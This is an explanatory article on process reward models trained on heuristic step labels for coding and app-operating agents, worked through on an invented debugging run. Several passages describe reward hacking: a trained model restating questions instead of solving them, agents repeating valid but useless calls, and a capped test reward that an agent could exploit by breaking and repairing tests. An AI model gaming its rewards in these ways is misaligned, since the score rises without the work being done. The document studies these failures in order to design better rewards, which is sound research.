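# Process reward models trained on heuristic step labels for language-model agents, and how the labels can mislead

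## Step rewards for agents: the background

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a piece of work, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished result. Researchers first built PRMs to grade written solutions to mathematics problems line by line. They now also build them for agents, which are language models that work on a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. Each step is one turn, made up of the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. The sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a trajectory, or run.

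A PRM learns from labelled past steps, but these labels are hard to get because people who can judge the 37th step of a debugging session are expensive. Many developers therefore write a rule that labels steps using the record of the run. For example, the rule might label a step as good if a failing test began to pass, the step opened a relevant file, or the tool call ran without an error. These signs are called progress indicators, and the resulting labels are called heuristic step labels. The labels cost very little, but they can be systematically wrong, and training then pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the rule labels as good.

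Two other kinds of step reward differ from a process reward model (PRM) trained on a rule's labels. A rule can serve as the reward directly, or a general-purpose language model can be prompted to grade steps without a rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes rule-based rewards, which a program checks, from PRM rewards, which a model predicts. It argues that PRMs therefore bring back the opacity and openness to gaming that checkable rewards were meant to remove. This criticism of PRMs is fair, but it slightly understates the weakness of rules, since an agent can satisfy a transparent check without getting any closer to its goal.

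### An invented run

The following invented example recurs throughout. A code repository has twelve tests. Ten pass, and two target tests, A and B, fail. The agent has to make A and B pass without breaking the other ten.

1. It searches for the error message, and the results list parser.py.
2. It opens utils.py and rules it out.
3. It opens parser.py, where the fault lies.
4. It runs the failing tests to reproduce the fault.
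5. It edits the code, and A passes.
6. It makes the first half of a two-part change, which breaks one of the ten tests that used to pass.
7. It makes the second half, and everything passes.
8. It submits.

The run succeeded, so its outcome reward, a single reward at the end for whether the agent did the task, is 1.

### What one reward at the end leaves out

Outcome rewards for software agents usually resemble the one in the invented example. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), for instance, the agent may take up to 50 actions, and the reward is 1 if its final patch passes a set of held-out tests and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to dispute, but it provides only one bit of information about the whole run. In the invented example, step 3, which found the fault, gets the same 1 as step 2, which was a detour. In a run of a hundred steps, that one bit would still be the only information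 about which steps helped.

The problem is worse in failed runs. *TSR* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, describes a shopping agent that must search for an item, open its page, choose the right colour and click to buy. If the agent does everything except the last click, the whole run gets a reward of zero. An early mistake can also make the task impossible to complete, and every sensible step after it then gets the same zero as the mistake.

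The effect on training is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for the run, a measure of how much better it did than a baseline, which here is the average of the group:

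$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it wrote in runs with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it wrote in runs with a negative advantage.

If an agent attempts the repository task four times and only the first run succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed run gets about −0.58. Every step in a run gets that run's advantage. If the first two runs both opened parser.py but the second then botched the edit, opening the file gets +1.73 in the first run and −0.58 in the second, although it was a good move both times. If all four runs had failed, every advantage would be zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the group would supply no learning signal.

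The problem is slightly less severe than this suggests. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that when runs in a group begin with the same text, GRPO in effect gives that shared opening a step reward equal to the average outcome of the runs that share it. If the first two runs above had identical openings, the average of +1.73 and −0.58 would be +0.58, which is the advantage that a reward of 0.5 would produce in this group. The proof assumes a common variant of the loss and one update per batch. Sullivan and Koller found plenty of overlap when they trained small models on mathematics, but the openings must match token for token. Two agents that open the same file after differently worded thoughts share nothing from the first differing word onwards, so the shared reward is likely to cover only the start of a long run.

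### The process reward model and its two uses

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step an agent takes, given the task, the history up to that point and the step itself. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the uses of that score into two categories.

A PRM can choose among an agent's candidate actions at each turn, or among complete runs, without changing the agent. Its scores can also serve as the reward for training the agent. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested both uses on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Three rounds of training against PRM scores raised a three-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar games from 64.9% to 88.1%. Letting a PRM choose among 16 candidate responses at every turn raised the final agent's rate to 91.0%. This had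 helped an earlier, weaker version much more, raising its rate from 73.9% to 84.3%.

A PRM that works well for selecting among an agent's actions may still work poorly for training. In selection, its errors can only promote actions the agent was already likely to take. In training, the agent shifts towards whatever scores well, including actions the PRM scores too highly by mistake. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selection and search where reliable step rewards exist. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task). A best-of-16 result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM is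 safe to train against.

### Three things a step label can mean

What step scores measure has changed since the first large set of step labels, which came from people. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They used the resulting PRM only to choose among finished solutions, and solved 78% of the problems in a test subset this way. By the end of that year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had replaced the human labellers with sampled continuations. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on whether these attempts reach the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, then argued that the label should be the change in the chance of success from before the step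 to after it, rather than the chance itself.

A step label can record correctness (whether the step is right in itself), value (how likely success is after the step) or progress (how much the step raised the chance of success). If V is the chance of success just before the step and Q is the chance just after it, the value label is Q and the progress label is Q − V. Both depend on which agent completes the task, since a strong agent can succeed from states where a weak one would fail.

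Correctness is the hardest of these to define, though it looks like the simplest. The labelling instructions of Lightman and colleagues already mixed in some progress: a correct and reasonable step counted as positive only if it also moved towards the solution, and otherwise as neutral. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step, and defines one as a step that appears in at least one correct solution. This definition works tolerably for a proof but badly for an agent with an undo command, because almost any step, even deleting a file that is later restored, appears in some run that ends well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also treats the correctness of a single action as not clear-cut for agents, unlike in mathematics.

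Step 2 of the invented run shows how the meanings differ. Suppose we restart the agent many times from just before it opens utils.py, and many times from just after. It fixes the repository in 70% of the first set of runs and 66% of the second.

| Meaning of the label | Question | Label for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Was this a sound thing to do? | Correct |
| Value | How likely is success from here? | 0.66 |
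| Progress | How much did this step change that likelihood? | −0.04 |

A PRM trained on correctness labels would learn to give step 2 a high score, because checking a plausible file and ruling it out is sound practice. Success is still likely after step 2, mostly because step 1 had already found parser.py, so a PRM trained on value labels would learn to give it a decent score. One trained on progress labels would learn to give it a slightly negative score, because going straight to parser.py would have saved a turn and kept an irrelevant file out of the agent's context. If utils.py had been the most likely source of the problem, ruling it out might well have raised the chance of success and made the progress label positive.

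Value labels and progress labels can rank the same steps in opposite orders. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Value labels rank the first step higher, even though it did harm, because it started from a better position. A search procedure that keeps only the highest values will keep that step and discard the position from which the agent was making progress.

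### Labels from sampled continuations

A computer can estimate a step's value or progress, but not its correctness, without anyone judging the step. The Monte Carlo approach makes these estimates by random sampling. Wang and colleagues use a model called the completer to finish the solution N times from a given step. The hard label is 1 if any of the N answers is right and 0 otherwise, and the soft label is the fraction that are right. They used eight continuations per step, over about 440,000 solutions, and trained on the hard labels.

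They labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and compared the hard labels with these. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell as they added more continuations, apparently because a wrong step then had more chances to lead to the right answer by luck. They also tested an early relative of the heuristic labels for agents, a rule that counted a step as correct if its number matched a number in a reference solution. The rule agreed with the hand labels 75% of the time, against 85% for a mid-sized completer. The sample is small, but one would expect the completer to do better, and the rule was still somewhat useful.

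Using the PRM as a reward improved results modestly. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with an outcome reward model scored 81.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 31.3% on the harder MATH set. With step rewards, it scored 84.1% and 33.0%. Setlur and colleagues cite gains of only one or two percent from automatic PRMs in earlier work as a reason to doubt their use. They attribute the small gains to labels that had the wrong meaning.

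Progress has to be measured from continuations by a different model, which the team calls the prover. If the model under training supplies the continuations itself, adding the progress reward produces the same updates as the outcome reward alone. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so in both cases no step changes the chance of success. The useful provers lie in between, and some are weaker than the model they help to train. When the team instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of success after each step, the model learned to restate the question and never solve it, because restating left that chance high. With progress rewards from a suitable prover, reinforcement learning needed about a sixth as many samples as with outcome rewards. All of these results are for mathematics.

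### Why agents make continuations expensive

Continuing a half-finished agent run is harder than continuing a half-finished proof, which only requires adding more text. The environment must be restored to its state after step t before the agent can act in it again, and this must be done several times for every step. At eight continuations per step, a run of fifty steps needs nearly 400 further partial runs, each with its own tool calls. Some actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, can't be undone, so the agent can't go back and try something else. *R-WoM* (2025), on agents that operate a computer, calls trial and error infeasible for this reason and has a model predict the consequences instead. *PRO-CUA* (2026) avoids repeated live browsing by scoring candidate actions without executing them. A PRM receives the screenshot and the proposed click and gives a yes-or-no reward,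 but nobody observes what the click would have done.

Runs are easier to restart from the middle when the agent works in a repository. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses sandboxes that can save and restore snapshots of their state, so the agent can branch off partway through a run. It assumes that the same action always has the same effect, and it filters out training tasks where this does not hold. Choudhury uses no snapshots. He runs the agent from the start 10,000 times per round of training and averages the outcomes of all runs that pass through the same state and action. Runs share a state and action often enough for this in a text game with short stock commands, but they seldom will in a repository, where the state includes everything the agent has read and written so far.

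Even where the state can be restored, the labels may not justify the computation. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) reports a trial with agents that repair computer networks. Each continuation required rebuilding an emulated network, injecting the faults again, replaying the recorded actions and letting the agent carry on. The estimated chance of success did not change for 75 of 102 selected actions, including all 19 that a separate replay of the network's state had marked as harmful. In 85 of the 102 cases the estimate was already zero before the action, so a harmful action could not lower it. This is the weak-prover problem again, in a setting where each sample takes a lot of computation. Valuing every action in 30 runs would have taken 114,520 resumed episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. The replay, which calculates by rule how far the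 network is from repair after each action, needed no model inference.

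## Choosing a progress indicator and writing the labelling rule

A labelling rule needs a progress indicator and a formula that turns it into a label. The indicator matters more, since no formula can recover information the indicator lacks. Existing systems measure progress by the status a tool returns, the state of the task, similarity to a successful run, a list of milestones, or the probability the model itself assigns to the correct answer.

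### Whether the tool call worked

The easiest progress indicators to obtain are already in the log. Every shell command returns an exit status, which by convention is zero when the command succeeds, and every tool call either parses or fails to parse. A rule can label a step positive when the call was well formed, or when it ran without an error.

A command can fail even when the step moves the task forward. A test runner returns an error when a test fails, so step 4 of the invented run gets a bad label even though it reproduced the fault. The search command grep returns an error status when it finds no match, even if the agent needed to know that there was none. A zero status, which signals success, can be just as misleading. Listing the same directory for the tenth time returns zero but makes no progress. If the agent pipes its test output through a second command that keeps only the last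 few lines, the shell by default reports the status of the second command, so a failing test run looks like a success.

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that rewards for valid or successful tool calls mostly measure compliance with a protocol, and that agents can game them. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that if a language-model judge rewards actions that execute but achieve nothing, the agent can get stuck repeating them.

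Both teams still check validity, but in a way that is hard to exploit. A malformed call gets −1 before weighting and a well-formed call gets 0, so an agent can't accumulate reward by making valid calls. The size of the penalty should be chosen carefully. Cui and colleagues multiply it by 0.25, which makes the penalty for one malformed call equal to the total progress reward for a complete bug fix. If an agent tries to edit the protected test files, their system undoes the edit and applies the same penalty.

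### Whether the state of the task changed

A rule can instead label a step by what the command did: which tests now pass, which files have changed, and which files the agent has opened. The criteria for which changes count as progress usually come from an answer key, such as hidden tests or the list of files changed in the developers' fix. A rule that depends on a key can only be used on training tasks that come with one.

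*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) combines five such signals: whether the action ran successfully, whether it opened a relevant file, whether it modified a target file, the test results, and whether the agent was repeating itself. To produce the labels for training the PRM, the rule adds discounted rewards from later steps to each step's own reward and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give the weights of the five signals. Combining them makes the labels hard to interpret, because a label of 0.5 could go to a step that opened the right file or to one that merely did nothing wrong.

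### The SWE-MILE potential

Cui and colleagues publish every number in their rule, which makes it a better case to study. Their agents fix bugs in code repositories. The rule assigns each state a potential, a number that represents progress on the task, and rewards the agent for changes in it. The potential has two parts, one for files found and one for tests fixed.

The first part is the navigation potential. The dataset's annotations or the developers' fix show which files are relevant. If there are $n$ of them, file number $i$ has an exposure score $q_{i,t}$ after step $t$. The score is 0 if the file has not come up, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. The rule keeps the highest score each file has reached and takes the average:

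$$\Phi_t^{\text{navi}} = \frac{q_{1,t} + q_{2,t} + \dots + q_{n,t}}{n}$$

The rule uses both the agent's command and its output, so trying to open a file gets no credit if the result is "file not found". The rule works best when the agent has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. When the agent has only a shell, a program has to parse the commands to work out which files the agent read, and the program misses some of them.

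The second part is the verification potential. Let $p_t$ be the share of target tests that the agent has fixed so far, and $b_t$ the share of the originally passing tests that are now broken. Then

$$\Phi_t^{\text{veri}} = p_t - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b_t > 0] - 0.5\, b_t$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b_t > 0]$ is 1 if any such test is broken and 0 otherwise. The flat penalty of 0.1 is there because the tests that already pass often outnumber the target tests by ten or a hundred to one. If an edit breaks one of 500 working tests, the proportional penalty is only 0.001, which would vanish next to the reward for fixing a target test. The verification potential is 1 when all target tests pass and nothing is broken, and it can fall to −0.6 if the agent fixes nothing and breaks everything else.

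The rule weights the two parts and takes the difference between successive states:

$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,\Phi_t^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\,\Phi_t^{\text{veri}}, \qquad r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

These differences add up to the final potential minus the initial one, whatever steps the agent took. Reopening a file adds nothing. An agent that breaks a test loses some reward and gets the same amount back when it repairs the test. Cui and colleagues regard this as protection against reward hacking.

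They use the differences directly as reward alongside the outcome reward, and pass a discounted share back to earlier steps. They don't train a PRM because the hidden tests are always available during training. Scoring steps on new tasks without hidden tests would require training a model on these values.

### The eight steps under four rules

In the invented run, parser.py is the only relevant file. The table labels each step under four rules. The first marks a step positive if the exit status was zero, the second if more target tests pass than before, and the third copies the run's outcome to every step. The fourth, in the last column, is the SWE-MILE reward, shown with its arithmetic.

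| Step | Exit status zero | More target tests pass | Copy of the outcome | SWE-MILE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search lists parser.py | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.01 |
| 2. Opens utils.py | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Opens parser.py | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04 |
| 4. Runs the failing tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Edits the code; A passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.10 |
| 6. First half of a change; one test breaks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.5) = −0.03 |
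| 7. Second half; everything passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.13 |
| 8. Submits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.25 |

In steps 6 and 7, the verification potential is 0.35 while the test is broken. Half the target tests pass, which gives 0.5. One of the ten other tests is broken, so the penalty is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The sum of 0.25 is the full potential of a solved task, 0.05 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.

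Only steps 5 and 7 are positive under all four rules, so training with any of them would teach an agent to make edits that fix tests. The labels differ for the other steps, which are mostly searching, reading and checking. SWE-MILE is the only rule that marks step 6 as damaging, although that step was also half of the fix. It gives no credit for ruling out utils.py or reproducing the fault.

Zeros are even more common in real runs than in this example. In one training run, Cui and colleagues recorded 9,600 attempts totalling about 455,000 steps. The agent changed the repository in about 38,000 of those steps, or one in twelve. The verification part of the potential can change only at those 38,000 steps, and the navigation part can rise at most twice for each relevant file, so most steps earn no reward of their own.

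The main overhead is running the tests after every change. A second sandbox repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent keeps working. Each test run took 7.3 seconds on average, and the wait at the end of an attempt was about two seconds. The method relies on the same edits always producing the same repository. Cui and colleagues expect this to hold in a sandbox but less reliably on live websites.

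They also train agents to write whole repositories from a specification, where a test run took more than five minutes. The nearly 75,000 test runs for 2,814 attempts come to about 6,400 hours of testing. The rule for these tasks drops the navigation part and uses the number of passing tests rather than their share. Each test is worth 0.1, and a single step can gain credit for at most three tests or lose it for at most six.

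That cap breaks the cancellation that was supposed to prevent reward hacking. Suppose an agent breaks nine tests in one step, for a capped penalty of 0.6, and then repairs them three at a time, for a total reward of 0.9. It ends where it started, but with a net reward of 0.3. Cui and colleagues report no agent doing this. They also merge consecutive edits to the same files into one test run, which removes the extra reward from the simplest cycles. Still, their argument about differences holds in full only without the cap.

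SWE-MILE's indicators miss some real differences too. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a test of a trivial formatting detail counts as much as a test of the central function. An agent also gets no navigation credit for finding a sound fix in a file the developers never touched.

### Whether the step resembles a successful run

Many tasks have no test suite to rerun after each step. For these, a rule can compare the run with successful runs. The crudest version checks each action against the reference action at the same point, which penalises every alternative route. *ProgRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for agents that operate the WikiHow app on an Android phone, uses a less strict comparison based on the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of actions that occurs in both runs in the same order, with other actions allowed in between.

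1. Collect the successful runs at a task. Put runs in the same group if the length of their longest common subsequence, divided by the length of the shorter run, is above 0.6.
2. Take the common subsequence of each group as a recipe. A task can have several recipes if there are several ways to do it.
3. For a run that needs labels, pick the recipe of which it completes the largest share. The steps that match the recipe are key steps.
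4. If a key step matches position $\kappa$ in a recipe of length $|L|$, give it the label $\kappa/|L|$. Give every other step the label of the last key step before it.

Two actions of different types never match, and two taps match only if they are identical. For typed text, the rule uses a language model's similarity score, so two differently worded search queries can still partly match.

Suppose the successful runs at our repository task have four actions in common: searching for the error, opening parser.py, editing parser.py and submitting. Suppose also that the rule counts any two edits to the same file as a match, and matches the recipe's edit to step 5. The eight steps then get the labels 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The label doesn't rise at step 7, even though that step completed the fix, and it rises as much for submitting as for finding the faulty file. A run that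 opened parser.py, made a useless edit and submitted would also end with a label of 1.

The method assumes that what successful runs have in common is what made them succeed, and that each part of the recipe is equally valuable. The first assumption can fail because an agent's successful runs may also share its habits. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents and could identify which one had produced a run from its pattern of actions with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for guessing. For one of them, Claude 4, 60% of all transitions went from reading one file to reading another. A recipe from that agent's successes might well include file reads that another agent doesn't need. Taking recipes from the agent under training is therefore safer, and *ProgRM* partly does this.

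This labelling method doesn't require restoring or rerunning the environment, but it needs at least one successful run of every task. For tasks where the agents never succeeded, *ProgRM* used a successful run written by hand. These labels would be hardest to get for the tasks where an agent most needs guidance.

The WikiHow benchmark provides its own rewards at milestones, so the team could check the labels. They trained one model on the recipe labels and another on labels from the benchmark's milestones. At key steps, the first model's progress estimates were off by an average of 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second model's by 0.036. The comparison somewhat favours the second model because its training labels came from the same kind of milestone as the test.

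The effect on the agents was small. An agent trained by imitation alone solved 84 of the 150 test tasks. Further training raised this to 88 with an outcome reward model, 89 with recipe labels and 93 with the benchmark's milestones. A one-task lead is no evidence that recipe labels beat outcome rewards, and a five-task lead is only weak evidence that milestones do.

### Whether the step met a milestone

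A designer can also list the milestones a solution must reach and label each step by whether it reaches one. In the published systems, a language model writes the list, checks steps against it, or does both, so the distinction between a rule and a language-model judge is less clear here.

*Web-Shepherd* (2025), a PRM for web agents, leaves both the progress indicator and the labelling rule to a model, which generates a checklist for the task and scores steps against it. The paper's analysis of common errors includes a low score for a scroll that would have revealed the wanted information one step later. The model also invented checklist items, for example by assuming that a website could filter its results when it couldn't. An invented item can do more damage than one bad score, because no step can satisfy it and the agent may learn to look for the missing feature.

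Zheng and colleagues avoid most of this by taking milestones from a successful run. Their system, ADMIRE, trains agents that operate phone apps. When an agent first succeeds at a task, GPT-4o summarises the run as a short list of checkpoints, such as "Search button clicked". When the agent later succeeds by a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. Human raters gave the final lists 4.42 out of 5 on average and found invented content in fewer than 5% of them.

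Milestones are checked at every step, so the check is done by a rule. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the description of the agent's action and the text of the next milestone into vectors. If their cosine similarity is above 0.75, the step counts as reaching the milestone and earns the similarity score as its reward. On 500 hand-labelled pairs, this method was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds in total, while GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time and took 780 seconds. Because the rule compares two pieces of text, it could presumably credit a tap that missed its target if the description matched the milestone.

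ADMIRE checks each step only against the next milestone. Zheng and colleagues introduced this to stop agents from collecting milestones out of order, and they argue that it makes the matching more precise. But if the rule misses milestone 2 when the agent reaches it, the agent gets no credit for any later milestones, however clearly it reaches them.

The same thing happens when the list of milestones goes out of date. In a task about deleting a note, Zheng and colleagues kept the milestones fixed during training, and the agent reached the later ones much less often once it had found a different route. With revised milestones, it kept reaching all four frequently. The benefit to the finished agent is less clear. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, their larger model solved 51 tasks with revised milestones and 48 with fixed ones written by people. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones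 did slightly better. The same model solved 46 AndroidWorld tasks when trained on outcome rewards and 42 when GPT-4o scored every step.

ADMIRE also uses different formulas for successful and failed runs. In a successful run, only the steps that hit a milestone earn milestone reward. In a failed run that reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, every step earns a base reward of $k/K$, and a step that hit a milestone also earns half its similarity score. Useless steps in a failed run therefore earn reward if the run reached any milestones. Removing the base reward hurt performance more than any other change to the reward that Zheng and colleagues tested.

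Both ADMIRE and the recipes depend on a first success. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) instead gets milestones for software tasks from the developers' own fix. This makes many more tasks usable, because two strong models never produced a working patch for 65% and 70% of the tasks in its training pool, respectively. One language model works backwards from the fix and proposes the facts and intermediate products that an agent would need. A second model removes any item that nobody would think to look for without having seen the fix. The remaining items form a graph of prerequisites.

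The score of a step is then

$$\text{Prog}_t = \frac{\text{items newly established at step } t}{\text{items whose prerequisites were already in place}}$$

and it drops to zero if the step established any item before its prerequisites. If two facts were within reach before step 3 of the invented run, and opening parser.py established one of them, the step scores 0.5. Reading a file can thus earn as much as an edit. An item counts as established if the agent took the right kind of action and a language model judges that the output supports the fact. The authors use the scores only to select runs for other models to imitate. No agent has trained against them, so their resistance to gaming is an open question.

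### Whether the correct answer became likelier

If a question has a short known answer, a rule can measure how probable that answer is to the model before and after a step. A method called IGPO does this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, describe its reward as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer $a$ from one turn to the next. With $h_t$ for everything in the agent's context after turn $t$, this is

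$$r_t = \log P(a \mid h_t) - \log P(a \mid h_{t-1})$$

A search that finds a passage containing the answer should earn a large reward, and one that returns irrelevant results should earn almost none. The reward resembles the progress label Q − V, but uses the probability the model currently assigns to the known answer instead of its chance of success. Scoring the known answer at each turn takes some extra computation, but there is no need to run continuations or restore the environment. The reward also credits information-gathering steps directly, which a rule based on test results can't do.

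This indicator would be much harder to use on a repository, because a bug can have many correct fixes and the probability of any one exact patch is tiny, whatever the agent has learned.

With the logarithm, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gets the same reward, 2.3, as a rise from one in ten to certainty. If the model's estimates are poor, meaningless changes can get large rewards.

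This may partly explain IGPO's poor results in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who trained several models on the same data with either IGPO or a plain outcome reward. Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of questions correctly with IGPO and 49.5% with the outcome reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a weaker model without instruction training, answered 29.7% correctly with IGPO and 45.5% with the outcome reward, and its IGPO-trained agent settled into exactly one search per question. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the weak model, whose probabilities they think are too noisy to show what a search contributed.

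The indicator also depends on what the model already knows. In the same experiments, the document collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The agent trained on outcome rewards still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once during training, presumably from memory in many cases. When a model already gives the right answer a high probability, even an excellent search can raise that probability only a little.

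### What a designer has to record

Two teams can use the same indicator and still produce different labels, so the labelling rule has to specify more than the indicator. It should first state whether labels are binary or graded. Binary labels also require a decision about zero rewards. In the SWE-MILE rewards in the table, steps 2, 4 and 8 have a reward of zero and step 6 has a negative reward. If a positive label requires a reward above zero, all four steps are labelled negative. If a reward of zero is enough, only step 6 is. This choice changes three of the eight labels, and the proportion would be much higher in real runs. Designers can also give zero-reward steps a neutral label.

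Graded labels avoid this cut-off but require a stronger assumption about how much each step is worth relative to the others. Under the SWE-MILE weights, opening the faulty file counts two-fifths as much as fixing one of two target tests. Nobody measured that ratio; Cui and colleagues chose weights that worked well in training, and their agents got worse when either weight was too large.

The designer also has to choose whether each label measures the progress reached so far (a level) or the progress made in that step (a change). *ProgRM* uses levels as labels and takes differences only when it computes rewards. Under the invented recipe above, the label for the detour in step 2 is 0.25 as a level and 0 as a change.

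Thresholds are worth recording too, even those that look like technical details, such as the 0.6 for grouping runs, the 0.75 for matching milestones and the 0.2 for a path in a list of search results. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs by trying different values on the 500 hand-labelled pairs. This check is easy to copy and also gives an error rate to report with the labels.

Finally, the record should define what counts as a step. On the same benchmark, Oderinwale found that agents averaged from 13 to 65 steps per run. Part of the gap comes from the software around the model, but even within one such framework the averages ranged from 17 to 65. If a rule subtracts a small amount for every step without progress, it subtracts several times as much from the agent that takes the most steps as from the one that takes the fewest, for the same task. An agent with only a shell can also search, edit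 and test in a single command, and all three actions then get one label.

The choice also affects which step gets the credit. If the rule can read only the agent's own test runs, credit for an improvement goes to the step that next runs the tests instead of the edit that caused it. Merging steps also makes credit less precise. Suppose steps 5, 6 and 7 of the invented run all edit parser.py, and a designer applies the merging that Cui and colleagues use for whole repositories, which splits the net change evenly. Each step then gets 0.20/3, or about 0.067, and the labels don't show the broken test in step 6.

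## What the labels say of information-gathering steps

Information-gathering steps, such as searching, reading files or reproducing a bug, change what the agent knows but not the state of the task. A rule that scores steps only by changes in that state therefore gives them zero.

In the invented run, step 2 ruled out utils.py and step 4 reproduced the fault, but both score zero under the SWE-MILE rule, and a strict cut-off turns those zeros into negative labels. Graded rewards can have the same problem. The rewards for the eight steps total 0.25, an average of about 0.03, so a training method that compares each step with the average will treat steps 2 and 4 as worse than average.

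Passing later rewards back to earlier steps removes the zeros. With a discount of 0.95 per step, step 2 gets a total of 0.20 and step 4 gets 0.18. But step 1, the search that found parser.py, also gets 0.20. The agent would also have earned 0.20 by listing the same directory again instead of opening utils.py. The discounted total mostly reflects what happened after a step and is very weak evidence of whether the step itself was worth taking.

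### The choice and what it turned up

Suppose a fault is equally likely to lie in any of three files, and the agent can open one of them before it has to choose a file to edit. If it edits without looking, it picks the right file with probability 1/3. If it opens a file first, there is a 1/3 chance that it finds the fault and knows where to edit. Otherwise, the chance for each of the two remaining files rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Its chance of editing the right file is then

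$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Looking first doubles the agent's chance of success, from 1/3 to 2/3. Decision theorists call this gain of 1/3 the value of information. It is a property of the choice to look, and it is the same whichever file the agent opens.

The SWE-MILE rule instead scores information-gathering steps by their results. The table assumes that a search has already listed all three paths, so 0.04 of the navigation reward for the relevant file remains.

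| What the opened file holds | Probability | Chance of editing the right file afterwards | Gain over editing blind | SWE-MILE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.04 |
| No fault | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.013 |

A third of the value of looking comes from cases where the file turns out to be the wrong one (2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9, out of a total of 1/3), and the rule records nothing in those cases.

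This matters less than it seems when the agent is choosing between files. Over many tasks, the file most likely to hold the fault also earns the highest average reward, so training still pushes the agent towards sensible guesses about where to look. The problem is more serious when the agent is choosing between opening a file and making an edit. A blind edit has a 1/3 chance of fixing one of the two target tests, which is worth 0.10, so it earns 0.033 on average. Opening a file earns only 0.013, so a PRM trained on the immediate labels would learn to prefer the blind edit. Passing later rewards back reverses the order, because opening a file and then editing is then worth about 0.077.

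Reproducing a fault by running the failing tests earns less reward on average than reading a file. Reads are sometimes rewarded, so their average is positive, but the test run earns nothing under the SWE-MILE rule, even if the error message points to the faulty line.

The zero for step 2 is defensible, since utils.py was probably an unlikely place for the fault. The rule's weakness is that it gives the same zero for ruling out a file whether that file had a 2% or a 33% chance of holding the fault.

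Estimating the chance of success by sampled continuations doesn't solve this either. The progress label Q − V is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it, and the chance before it already includes the expected benefit of looking. In the three-file case, if the agent always uses its one look, V is 2/3 before the look. Q is then 1 if the file holds the fault and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the progress labels are +1/3 and −1/6. A sensible look gets a negative label in two cases out of three, even though the agent is better off for having looked whatever it finds.

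More samples won't show whether reading the file was a good choice, because the file has the same contents at every restart. Judging the choice requires averaging over the results the agent could reasonably have expected, and that takes labels from many similar tasks. A PRM can learn this average if it scores the action before seeing the result, but then it can't use the result to catch a command that went wrong.

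### How people label the same steps

AgentProcessBench, a benchmark published in 2026, shows how people label steps when the criteria allow for exploration. It contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. The trajectories cover 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA and GAIA require the agent to look up facts and combine them, while BFCL and τ²-Bench test tool calls in longer interactions.

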